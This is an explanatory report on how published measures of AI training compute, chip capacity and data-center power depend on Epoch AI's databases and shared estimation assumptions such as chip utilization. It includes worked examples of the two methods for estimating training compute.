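# How Measures of AI Inputs Depend on a Few Shared Datasets and Estimation Methods

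## What are AI input indicators, and why does it matter if they share a source?

AI input indicators are measured trends in what goes into developing artificial intelligence: the computing work used to train models, the number of specialized chips in the world, the money spent on both, and the efficiency of training methods. They differ from measures of what AI systems can do, such as scores on mathematics or programming tests. Many are growth rates. For instance, the computing work used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold), according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose databases supply many of the published trends in this field.

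People track inputs partly because outputs are hard to forecast. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) names compute (computing work, or the capacity for it), data and better algorithms as the factors behind progress, and studies compute because it is the easiest to quantify. It treats compute as a proxy for progress because earlier research had linked models' abilities to their scale. Regulators also use compute, since some AI rules apply only above a fixed amount of training compute. Chips and buildings are earlier signs of growth. Epoch AI (2026), in its report on 2025, argues that the construction of large data centers shows how fast the capacity for AI development is expanding, because developers need compute for experiments as well as for large training runs. Algorithmic efficiency is also an input indicator because a better method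 produces a better model on the same hardware, which a count of chips would miss.

### The terms

One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 16,000 years to do this, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips.

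Training compute is the number of operations attributed to training one model, and it depends on which stages are counted. Developers of language models begin with pre-training, a long stage in which they adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until it predicts text well across a very large collection. Post-training is any training that follows, including fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust the model using a reward for good answers. The final training run produces the released model, but earlier experiments, abandoned runs and the generation of training data also use compute. Two sources can therefore publish different training figures for the same model without either being wrong.

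Inference means running a trained model, either for users or in the developer's own research. It takes a large share of total compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Utilization is the share of a chip's advertised peak speed that a training run achieves. It falls short of 100 percent partly because data arrive late from memory or from neighboring chips. At 40 percent utilization, the chip advertised at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day, compared with 8.6 × 10¹⁹ at its peak speed. Estimating training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run therefore requires a known or assumed value for utilization.

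Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If developers once needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score and now need 10²³, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Calculating that increase requires knowing or estimating both training compute figures.

### Epoch AI

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on hundreds of machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. That work led to the 2022 paper, for which Sevilla and colleagues compiled the training compute of 123 milestone systems, incorporating parts of three other collections with permission. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022, training compute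 doubled about every six months. A separate group of much larger models appeared in late 2015 with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and compute within that group doubled about every ten months.

Such results depend heavily on which models are included. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, fitted a single trend to 15 systems and found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold growth a year. The 2022 paper's figure for most models, 5.7 months, comes to a little over fourfold a year. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the difference to the earlier analysis's small sample and single trend line. They acknowledged that they had chosen the models in their own large-scale group by intuition, had justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and were not confident in the distinction.

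All six of the paper's authors were among the seven founders that Epoch (now Epoch AI) named when it announced its launch. Its purpose then was to forecast when AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Jaime Sevilla, the paper's first author, is Epoch AI's director. *The Epoch AI Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024) profiled him in TIME when he was 28. Epoch's first fiscal sponsor, the research organization Rethink Priorities, gave it a legal home. Epoch became an independent nonprofit in early 2025. At the start of 2026, it reported 21 full-time staff and a board of four: Sevilla, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Maria de la Lama. It raised $10.3 million in 2025 and spent $5 million.

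Most of Epoch AI's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists grants from Coefficient Giving totaling about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. That is about 96 percent of the donated money for which Epoch AI gives amounts, which excludes gifts under $70,000 and income from contracts. Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch's reports for its own forecasts of AI progress.

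The contracts matter because some of the clients are companies whose models Epoch AI measures. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all paid it for work on benchmarks or for evaluations of their models. Its clients also include the EU AI Office, the British government and investment firms. Epoch AI states that it does not lobby, that it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners, and that it keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It has not always disclosed this much. When OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, which tests AI capabilities on very hard mathematics problems, Epoch told only the contributors who asked that OpenAI was paying. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla called this a mistake. For its input data, Epoch publishes notes on how it reached individual estimates, and outsiders can check them. FrontierMath could not offer this safeguard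 because it is a private benchmark.

### The databases

The dataset from the 2022 paper is now a database of more than 3,500 models, the earliest from 1950. Epoch AI runs an automated web search each week for new releases, and its staff add others by hand. Epoch calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art on a recognized benchmark, collected over 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, cost more than a million dollars to develop, or mattered historically. Frontier models are those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. If a developer has published a model's training compute, Epoch copies the figure. Otherwise, its researchers estimate it from the model's architecture and training data or from the hardware and the length of the training run.

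Each estimate has a confidence label. Confident means accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, Likely within a factor of 10, and Speculative within a factor of about 30. The true value for a Confident entry of 10²⁵ FLOP could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵, and the top of a Speculative range is about 900 times the bottom.

Six databases carry most of the input data:

- AI Models, the descendant of the 2022 dataset, holds training compute, parameter counts, dataset sizes and other details of individual models.
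- Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* is a catalog of over 180 AI chips, with speeds and other specifications from the manufacturers' datasheets.
- Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives estimates of how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, on the basis of company earnings statements, analysts' estimates and press reports.
- Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides those chips among the companies that own them.
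- AI Chip Users, which Epoch launched in September 2026, covers the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference, whether they own it or rent it.
- Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers 96 large sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, on the evidence of satellite images and permits.

In October 2026 Epoch added a database of chip imports based on customs records. All of this data is free to download and reuse with credit to the source, so researchers who don't have time to read hundreds of technical reports can work from the same definitions, and anyone who spots an error can report it.

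The six are connected. Epoch's researchers chose chips for the hardware catalog by starting with those in their own list of notable models. The ownership figures split up the totals from the sales database. The researchers based the usage figures partly on their own analysis of data centers and on developers' disclosures of power capacity.

The chip databases also share a unit, the H100-equivalent, which converts a mix of chips into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert a chip, Epoch AI divides its peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by that of the H100. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch calls this an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications. The choice of measure can also change a trend considerably. Bogaart, Mantell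 and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that chips can improve at inference by much more than their raw speed suggests. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

### Common-cause error

Reliability engineers, who study equipment failures, speak of a common-cause failure when one event disables several components that are meant to back each other up. For example, a building might have two fire alarms, each of which has faults of its own that keep it silent in one fire out of 100. If those faults are independent, both alarms stay silent in only one fire out of 10,000, so the second alarm adds a lot of protection. But if both alarms run on one power supply that is dead in one fire out of 200, both are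 silent at least that often, which is at least 50 times as often as with independent faults alone. A third alarm on the same supply would hardly help.

A common-cause error, by analogy, is one mistake or omission that shifts several indicators because they share a source or an assumption. Epoch AI warns about something close to this in its ownership figures. Its uncertainty about how many Nvidia chips each company holds comes partly from uncertainty about how many Nvidia chips exist, which affects the figures for every company. If the estimate of the total is a fifth too high, the estimate for each company will be about a fifth too high as well, and comparing the companies won't reveal the error.

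Indicators can share the same data. One example, from early research on training compute, predates Epoch. According to Sevilla and colleagues, a 2019 addendum added ten older papers to Amodei and Hernandez's 2018 analysis, and in 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to their dataset and argued that growth had stalled. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser then projected training costs, starting from the 3.4-month doubling time in the 2018 analysis. An error in the data on the original 15 systems would have been a reason to recheck all of this later work.

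Indicators can also share an estimation rule, which is harder to notice because their lists of models may not overlap. For example, one group might collect language models from company reports while another independently collects image models from academic papers. Both know how many chips each developer used and for how long, but not the utilization, so both assume 40 percent. If the true value is 20 percent, both groups report twice the real compute. Because their results may still agree very well, finding the error would require a check against something else, such as a developer's own count of the operations it ran.

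In practice, Sevilla and colleagues credit Amodei and Hernandez with introducing two methods for estimating training compute. One uses the model's design and data, and the other uses its hardware and training time. Epoch's researchers still work from the same two kinds of information. A shared rule can still be a good one. If 40 percent is about right, both imaginary groups are about right too. But the second group's result is weaker evidence for the 40 percent than it looks, because the group assumed that number at the start.

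How much a shared source affects the published trends depends on how many of them use Epoch's data, how its researchers estimate a figure when a developer publishes none, how much compute the training figures leave out, and how the trends change when developers disclose little. Once these are known, one can trace how a single wrong number affects the growth rates and check whether it also affects estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Chip and data-center records might provide a separate check, or they might share too much with the figures they are meant to test. There is also some outside evidence, and how much confidence the indicators deserve as a group depends heavily on how well they agree with it.

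## How many published indicators rest on the same data?

Many of the input indicators reach policymakers through two reports, and both take their charts of training compute from Epoch AI. The first is the AI Index, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to Quartz, policymakers, journalists and executives cite it widely. The second is the International AI Safety Report, which governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

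### The AI Index

The first four sections of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), Chapter 1 of the 2026 AI Index, cover models, chips, data centers and energy. Epoch AI is the stated source for 20 of their 36 figures: all 14 on notable models, all four on hardware and chip capacity, and two of the four on the energy and emissions of training.

The 20 figures cover many subjects, from the countries that release models to the energy efficiency of chips, but they seem to come from only three of Epoch's databases. Judging by what they plot, 16 use mainly AI Models, two use the hardware catalog and two use AI Chip Sales. One entry in AI Models can therefore appear in several figures. Grok 3, for example, is a labeled point in the charts of training time and of the power that training requires.

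The remaining 16 figures come from elsewhere:

- Cloudscene, which tracks data centers, is the source for two figures on where they are.
- De Vries-Gao is the source for three on the power demand of AI hardware.
- The International Energy Agency (IEA) is the source for two, on the cost of GPU computation and on data centers' electricity use.
- Jegham and colleagues are the source for two on the energy and carbon cost of answering a query.
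- Three figures in a discussion of whether developers will run out of training data have various sources, none of them Epoch.
- Stanford HAI made the last four itself: two on emissions from training and two on the energy and water that OpenAI's GPT-4o uses.

The emissions figures probably depend on Epoch as well. They cover 13 models, from AlexNet in 2012 (0.01 tons of CO₂ equivalent) to Grok 4 in 2025 (72,816 tons). Stanford HAI names only itself and a 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues as sources for these figures, but it says in its introduction to the energy section that the analysis draws on Epoch's model-level data, among other sources. Emissions depend partly on training time and chip efficiency, and Epoch's database lists the training time and hardware of many models. If the database has the wrong training time for Grok 4, the emissions figure is probably wrong too.

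Counting figures also misses numbers in the text. Stanford HAI compares a small open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, with the 3-trillion-parameter Grok 4 in a passage that links to Epoch's table of models. It also uses Epoch's projection that developers could run out of high-quality human text between 2026 and 2032.

Stanford HAI names a source under each AI Index chart. In its notes, it explains that Epoch AI selects notable models by hand, so the list is not a census. It also dates the data to February 12, 2026, and warns that the chip estimates show broad trends, not exact counts. Epoch AI also lists the AI Index among the clients that commissioned short data analyses from it in 2025.

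### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, summarizes research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Its section on capabilities by 2030 has three charts. Epoch is the source for two of them, which show the training compute of leading models and the estimated revenue of major AI companies. The third comes from METR, an organization that measures the length of software tasks AI agents can complete.

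According to the caption of the compute chart, the largest training runs have now likely exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. This claim is based on Epoch AI's estimates for individual models. The first model in Epoch's dataset above that level was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025 (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

Bengio and colleagues also put the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, the same rate that Epoch AI publishes for language models. They extend this rate to 2030 and project training runs with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today's. The projection is five years of fivefold growth (5⁵ = 3,125), so its accuracy depends on the growth rate. Five years of fourfold growth, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, would give about 1,000 times more compute, and sixfold growth, the high end, would give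 about 7,800 times more.

Some of the dependence is visible only in the references. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for AI in 2030 written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In one of them, progress continues because compute and data keep growing without hitting substantial limits. This is supported by two works, one of which is the Epoch source behind the compute chart. Bengio and colleagues also cite an Epoch analysis of training times for the statement that pre-training takes weeks or months. For the number of chips involved, they cite a paper on AI supercomputers co-written by Lennart Heim, one of Epoch's founders.

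Some of the same people worked on both the dataset and the report. The report's writing group included Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Tom Davidson, who sits on Epoch's board, and Jaime Sevilla was an informal reviewer. Their involvement probably improved the report, because people who compile a dataset are well placed to notice when someone misreads it. But they can't serve as an outside check on the dataset.

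### How the figures spread

Other publications then repeat the figures and leave out some of the information about their origin. For example, a legal blog post, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, repeats that the largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and attributes this to the Safety Report. The post and the report therefore rest on the same estimates.

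The AI Index's figure for the power capacity of AI data centers, 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, starts from Epoch's estimate of how many AI chips companies have sold. The rated power of those chips adds up to about 11.8 gigawatts. Multiplying by about 2.5, to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment, gives 29.6 gigawatts. With a multiplier of 2, the estimate would be 23.6 gigawatts.

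Stanford HAI explains the multiplier next to its chart. *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, an article from the United Nations University, repeats the total and the Index's comparison with New York State's peak demand. It doesn't mention the multiplier or Epoch, though it refers readers to the full Index for data and methodology. It also repeats the 3.3-fold annual growth in chip capacity and the count of notable models from the United States and China.

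The wording can also mislead. Stanford HAI notes that many developers no longer publish parameter counts, but that training compute "can be estimated independently", meaning independently of the developers. UNU shortens this to "independently estimated training compute", which a reader could easily take to mean that someone other than the usual source had checked the estimates.

Crediting Epoch fully is not hard, and two charts on Dror Poleg's online data dashboard do so. *Frontier training compute* plots the highest estimate to date among the models in Epoch's database, with a warning that recent estimates may change. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows the total training compute of notable models by country and cites the Epoch file that supplies the data.

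The second chart also shows that two publishers can report different numbers from one source. When a model's developers come from two countries, Poleg gives each country half of the compute, while Stanford HAI, which counts models, counts the model once for each country. The numbers also vary with the date of the data. For 2025, the web version of the Index's own chapter lists 59 American and 35 Chinese notable models, and the PDF lists 50 and 30.

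Growth rates can differ in the same way. The Index's 3.3-fold rate describes the total capacity of the chips sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a rate of about 2.5-fold a year for the capacity sold in each quarter since 2024. Both rates come from Epoch, so disagreement between two indicators doesn't prove that they have separate sources.

### Forecasts

Forecasters usually start from current trends, so they need input data. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, has since used Epoch AI's work in its forecasting. Eli Lifland, a researcher there, told Epoch AI that the group took the recent rate of software progress from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' scores on many tests. That rate is a parameter in the group's model of when advanced AI will arrive and how fast AI will progress after that.

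The Capabilities Index measures what AI systems can do, so it doesn't directly use Epoch's estimates of training compute. But software progress is the part of the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, so a forecaster who calculates it from the index normally needs a figure for compute growth too, and that figure may also come from Epoch.

Coefficient Giving also often takes parameter values for its forecasts from Epoch's reports. If these forecasts and the AI Futures Project's model gave similar dates for advanced AI, some of the agreement could come from the numbers they share. How much would depend on how heavily each weights those numbers against its own assumptions.

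*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for *AI 2027*, instead models AI chip production from bottlenecks in the supply chain. It can't have used Epoch's chip sales database, which Epoch released in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, but it may have used earlier Epoch estimates. Dean also counts in H100-equivalents but defines them by "processing performance", while Epoch uses the peak rate of 8-bit operations, so their figures need to be converted to one definition before they are compared.

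Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects how much AI compute each region will have, draws heavily on Dean's forecast. It also uses historical growth rates and announced data-center projects, but an error in Dean's assumptions about the supply chain would probably still affect both forecasts, without any involvement from Epoch.

Epoch also makes forecasts from its own data. Its 2025 study of compute thresholds projected how many notable models will exceed a given amount of training compute. The projection combined six inputs, including investment in the largest training run and two from Epoch's database, the number of notable models each year and how training compute has varied between models. It puts the number of models exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 at 235 in the median scenario, 61 in the conservative one and 528 in the aggressive one.

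To test these scenarios, Epoch asked 13 of its staff to forecast two of the inputs, and the scenarios roughly matched the average forecast. This is fairly weak support, because the staff presumably knew the same data and trends. Epoch also added up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need in 2030. The median and aggressive scenarios needed an unreasonable amount, so Epoch lowered its investment assumptions. The electricity check was a better test because it could show that the scenarios were wrong.

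### Governments

In 2025 Epoch also briefed members of the US Congress, congressional staff and the British government's AI directorate. It lists a Federal Reserve note on AI competition between advanced economies among the publications that referenced its work.

The clearest case of Epoch's data reaching policymakers comes from Germany. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, who was also a core writer of the Safety Report, told Epoch that a report he co-wrote on Germany's compute strategy relied heavily on Epoch's database of GPU clusters. The report used the database to compare Germany's computing capacity with the rest of the world's, and it informed conversations with senior policymakers. Epoch collected this account, like Lifland's, in a survey that asked users how its research had helped them. Such a survey favors satisfied users, but Fox and Lifland both specified what they used.

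The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risks. Epoch tracks the models above that level, and the EU AI Office has paid it for consultations, but this doesn't show that the Office or the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, uses Epoch's database in making decisions. The threshold can be applied without the database because developers can count their own operations, although a regulator who wanted to check a developer's figure would need another estimate.

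### Where separate sources exist

The table traces some of these indicators back to their origins.

| Indicator | Immediate publisher | Underlying dataset | What that dataset rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, above 10²⁶ FLOP | Bengio and colleagues; repeated by Inside Privacy | Epoch's data on AI models | Developers' figures, or Epoch's estimates where there are none |
| Training compute by sector and country | Stanford HAI; similar charts by Poleg | Epoch's AI Models | The same |
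| Speed and energy efficiency of AI chips | Stanford HAI | Epoch's hardware catalog | Manufacturers' datasheets |
| World AI chip capacity, growing 3.3-fold a year | Stanford HAI; repeated by UNU | Epoch's AI Chip Sales | Company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports |
| Power capacity of AI data centers, 29.6 gigawatts | Stanford HAI; repeated by UNU | Epoch's chip sales estimates | The same, plus the chips' rated power and a multiplier of about 2.5 |
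| Emissions from training | Stanford HAI; repeated by UNU | The Index's own calculation, probably with Epoch's model data | Training time, chip efficiency and the carbon intensity of electricity |
| Rate of software progress | AI Futures Project | Epoch Capabilities Index | Test scores from developers, third parties and Epoch |
| Future AI compute by region | Europe 2031 | Dean's forecast, among other sources | Supply-chain bottlenecks and estimates |
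| Power demand of AI hardware | Stanford HAI | De Vries-Gao's estimates | Accelerators by maker, with assumptions about utilization and facilities |
| Number of data centers | Stanford HAI | Cloudscene | A count of facilities, whatever their size |
| Length of software tasks that AI can complete | Bengio and colleagues | METR's measurements | METR's tests of AI agents on tasks with known human completion times |

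The last three rows have sources other than Epoch, but not all of them are useful as checks. METR ran its own tests, but they measure what AI systems can do, so they can't confirm an estimate of training compute. Cloudscene counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. But it counts a small server building the same as a gigawatt campus, so the total is a poor measure of AI capacity.

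The IEA's figures are harder to classify. Stanford HAI took them from the agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, which Epoch lists among the publications that referenced its work. That listing doesn't show that the two charts in the Index use Epoch's data, but anyone who wants to use them as a check should first look up where the IEA got its numbers.

De Vries-Gao's estimates of power demand come closest to a separate check within the Index. The estimate for AI accelerators through the end of 2024 is about 5.2 gigawatts, and the chart built on Epoch's sales data gives 5.4 gigawatts for the rated power of chips at the same date. The totals that include cooling, networking and other equipment differ more, at about 9.4 gigawatts for de Vries-Gao and 13.5 for the Index. This is mostly because de Vries-Gao's total is about 1.8 times the accelerator figure, while the Index multiplies Epoch's figure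 by 2.5.

The agreement between the two chip estimates is encouraging, but some of it may be luck, because estimated demand and rated power are slightly different quantities. Both estimates may also use the same analysts' reports.

Every chart of training compute in the AI Index and the Safety Report comes from Epoch. The developers' own figures would be the best alternative, but Epoch's database already includes the published ones, so comparing it with them only shows whether Epoch copied them correctly. Testing one of Epoch's estimates requires a developer's figure that Epoch did not have when it made the estimate.

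## How is a model's training compute estimated when the developer does not report it?

When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI's researchers count the operations from the model's design and data, or multiply the speed of its chips by the training time. If they know too little for either method, they infer the compute from test scores. According to *Estimation*, the part of Epoch AI's database documentation that sets out these rules, they prefer counting whenever they have enough information, because a hardware estimate usually requires assuming the chips' utilization.

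### Chips and training time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

The number of chips and the training time are often combined into one figure, chip-time, so 128 chips running for two days make 256 chip-days. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's documentation and depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. It is higher for 16-bit arithmetic than for 32-bit arithmetic.

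Epoch's example is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train (the V100 is an Nvidia chip). It didn't give the number format, so Epoch's researchers assumed 16-bit numbers, as a large company would probably have used in 2020. At that format the V100's peak speed is 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s. They also assumed a utilization of 0.3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is:

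2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The V100 reaches 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s only on its tensor cores, which are built for multiplying matrices. Nvidia rates the chip's ordinary cores at about 31.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 15.7 × 10¹² for 32-bit numbers. The table shows the calculation repeated with these speeds and two values for utilization.

| Number format and V100 peak speed | FLOP at utilization 0.3 | FLOP at utilization 0.5 |
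|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on tensor cores, 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 1.35 × 10²² |
| 16-bit on ordinary cores, 31.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| 32-bit on ordinary cores, 15.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²¹ |

The number format affects the estimate more than utilization does. Raising utilization from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the estimate by two-thirds, while changing the number format cuts it to a quarter or an eighth. Developers don't always report the format, but the 16-bit assumption is probably right for ImageGPT, because OpenAI had good reason to use the fastest arithmetic its chips offered.

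Epoch AI has rules for filling such gaps. For models from before 2019, its researchers can usually assume 32-bit numbers. Epoch uses a language model to classify number formats across the database, and it misclassified 4 percent of 192 models in a test. If a developer doesn't name its chips, the researchers may guess from the company and the year, for example by assuming that Google used the TPU generation of the time.

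Utilization is the value most often missing. Epoch puts it at 30 to 50 percent for typical large training runs on many chips. When a developer doesn't report it, Epoch's researchers use a value from comparable models of about the same date. This is sensible, but one model's utilization can end up in the estimates for several others, and an error in it would affect those estimates too.

The evidence behind the usual utilization rates is fairly thin. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for other models in a summary of Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the guide that accompanied the 2022 dataset. They said they were uncertain which rate was best. Epoch AI also published a small study in which a researcher measured utilization directly. On an Nvidia P100, most types of model had a utilization between 0.3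 and 0.75. Two had values below 0.04, which the researcher considered implausible and attributed to the profiler, the software that counted the operations. The researcher had never estimated FLOP before and warned that the study might contain beginner's mistakes.

### Counting operations

The counting method starts with the number of operations in each of the model's layers. A fully connected layer with N inputs and M outputs has N × M connections. Each connection needs one multiplication and one addition, so running the layer once takes 2 × N × M operations. Adding up the operations in all the layers gives the number of operations in a forward pass, in which the model processes one piece of data.

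Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. For most models this costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so training on one piece of data costs about three forward passes. Multiplying by the number of training examples and the number of epochs (complete passes through the training data) gives the total:

training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × epochs

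In a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, the number of connections is roughly the number of parameters. If each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as one training example, the formula becomes:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs

A model with 100 billion parameters that sees 10 trillion tokens once would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

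Epoch AI tests the longer calculation on the original Transformer from 2017. This model has six pairs of encoder and decoder layers. Each pair contains three attention sublayers, which combine information from different tokens, and two fully connected sublayers. The steps are:

1. An attention sublayer needs about 2.6 × 10⁶ FLOP per token, and a fully connected sublayer needs about 1.7 × 10⁷.
2. The six pairs together need 6 × (3 × 2.6 × 10⁶ + 2 × 1.7 × 10⁷), or about 2.5 × 10⁸ FLOP per token.
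3. The final layer, which gives a score to each of 30,000 possible next tokens, needs another 6.1 × 10⁷, so the forward pass costs about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token.
4. The developers trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 × 10⁹ tokens in all.
5. Multiplying 3.1 × 10⁸ by 3 and by 7.5 × 10⁹ gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The short formula gives an answer about 1.4 times as high as the long calculation. The model has 213 million parameters, and 6 × 213 million × 7.5 × 10⁹ is 9.6 × 10¹⁸. The difference comes from the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. Looking up a row in the table needs no arithmetic, but its 62 million entries count as parameters. Without them, the short formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸, within 3 percent of the long calculation.

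This overshoot matters less for large models. Doubling a model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) doubles the size of the embedding table but quadruples the size of the fully connected layers. The embedding table's share of the parameters therefore shrinks as models grow, as long as the vocabulary doesn't grow quickly too.

The shortcut from parameters to compute works much less well for convolutional networks, which researchers used for most image recognition before transformers. These networks apply the same small filters across a whole image, so a larger image needs more operations but no more parameters. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, found that the correlation between parameters and the FLOP of a forward pass was 0.994 for transformers and 0.772 for convolutional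 networks. Sevilla and colleagues used results from that paper in some of their estimates.

For convolutional networks, a researcher has to add up the operations in each layer. Epoch AI lists formulas for this, but the one for convolutional layers appears to be wrong because it omits the filter size. A 3-by-3 filter needs nine times as many multiplications as a 1-by-1 filter. For a 224-by-224-pixel image and 3-by-3 filters, the printed formula gives about 5,600 times the correct number. Errors that large would stand out in the database, so the mistake is probably only in the documentation, but anyone who copies the formula would need to correct it.

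Software can also count the operations, as long as it recognizes every type of layer. In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) did over 6,000 training runs of models that make predictions from tables of data. They first measured compute with the tool calflops, then found that it had left out the matrix products inside the attention layers. They recalculated compute for the affected runs with their own formula. This changed the compute value recorded for each result, so they had to realign their measurements.

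### Comparing the two methods

For a few models, researchers can use both methods. When Sevilla and colleagues did this, the results differed by up to about a factor of two. To account for this in their trends, they multiplied each estimate by an independent random number between ½ and 2 and refitted the trend, repeating the process a thousand times. This shows how much independent errors could affect a growth rate, but it doesn't account for an error that all the estimates share, such as assuming too high a utilization for every model.

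In one recent example, the method of counting operations changes the estimate by a factor of two. *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy* (Jones, Noutahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 700 million parameters that generates microscope images of cells. The paper reports about 10¹² operations per image for a forward pass, and training on 256 images at a time for 150,000 steps. Multiplying these figures together, and by 3 to account for the backward pass, gives about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The paper counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, but Epoch counts them as two, so by Epoch's rules the total is about 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

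They also report that this training run took about 500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so the chips could have done 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP at full speed. At 30 percent utilization, the hardware method gives 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 2.3 times the count. The two methods agree only if utilization was about 13 percent.

The count is probably more accurate, since it needs fewer assumptions. Epoch's range of 30 to 50 percent describes large training runs, and this one used 16 chips. The 500 hours may also include work other than training. But if Jones and colleagues had reported only the hours, anyone using the standard range would have been off by at least a factor of two.

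### Conventions that change the figures

Even if two researchers agree on how a model was built, they can get different totals because they follow different conventions.

Counting methods differ most clearly for the multiply-add. A chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step, called a fused multiply-add. Epoch AI counts this as two FLOP, to match how manufacturers state chip speeds. Desislavov et al. and Hog et al. also count two. Jones et al. count one, which they describe as the convention in machine learning, and note that their figures are therefore about half the true FLOP.

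A multiply-add can be counted as one operation or two, as long as everyone in a comparison counts the same way. For example, Desislavov and colleagues count it as two and put a forward pass of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, at 1.42 × 10⁹ FLOP. Counting it as one would give 0.71 × 10⁹. If a researcher copied the second figure into a database that otherwise counts multiply-adds as two, AlexNet's estimated training compute would be half what it should be.

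Epoch does not adjust for number precision, so it counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the 32-bit operation is more work for the chip. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit operations, so a developer that moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training could double its recorded training compute without buying more chips or training for longer. Some of the growth in training compute over the past decade may come from developers moving to shorter number formats. For some older models that mainly used whole-number operations, Epoch counts those instead of floating-point operations.

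Mixture-of-experts models contain many groups of parameters, called experts, but use only a few of them for each token, so Epoch counts only the active experts. For a model that has a trillion parameters and uses 100 billion for each token, the short formula should use 100 billion. Using the full trillion would make the estimate ten times too high. If a developer publishes only the total, the researcher has to guess how many parameters are active.

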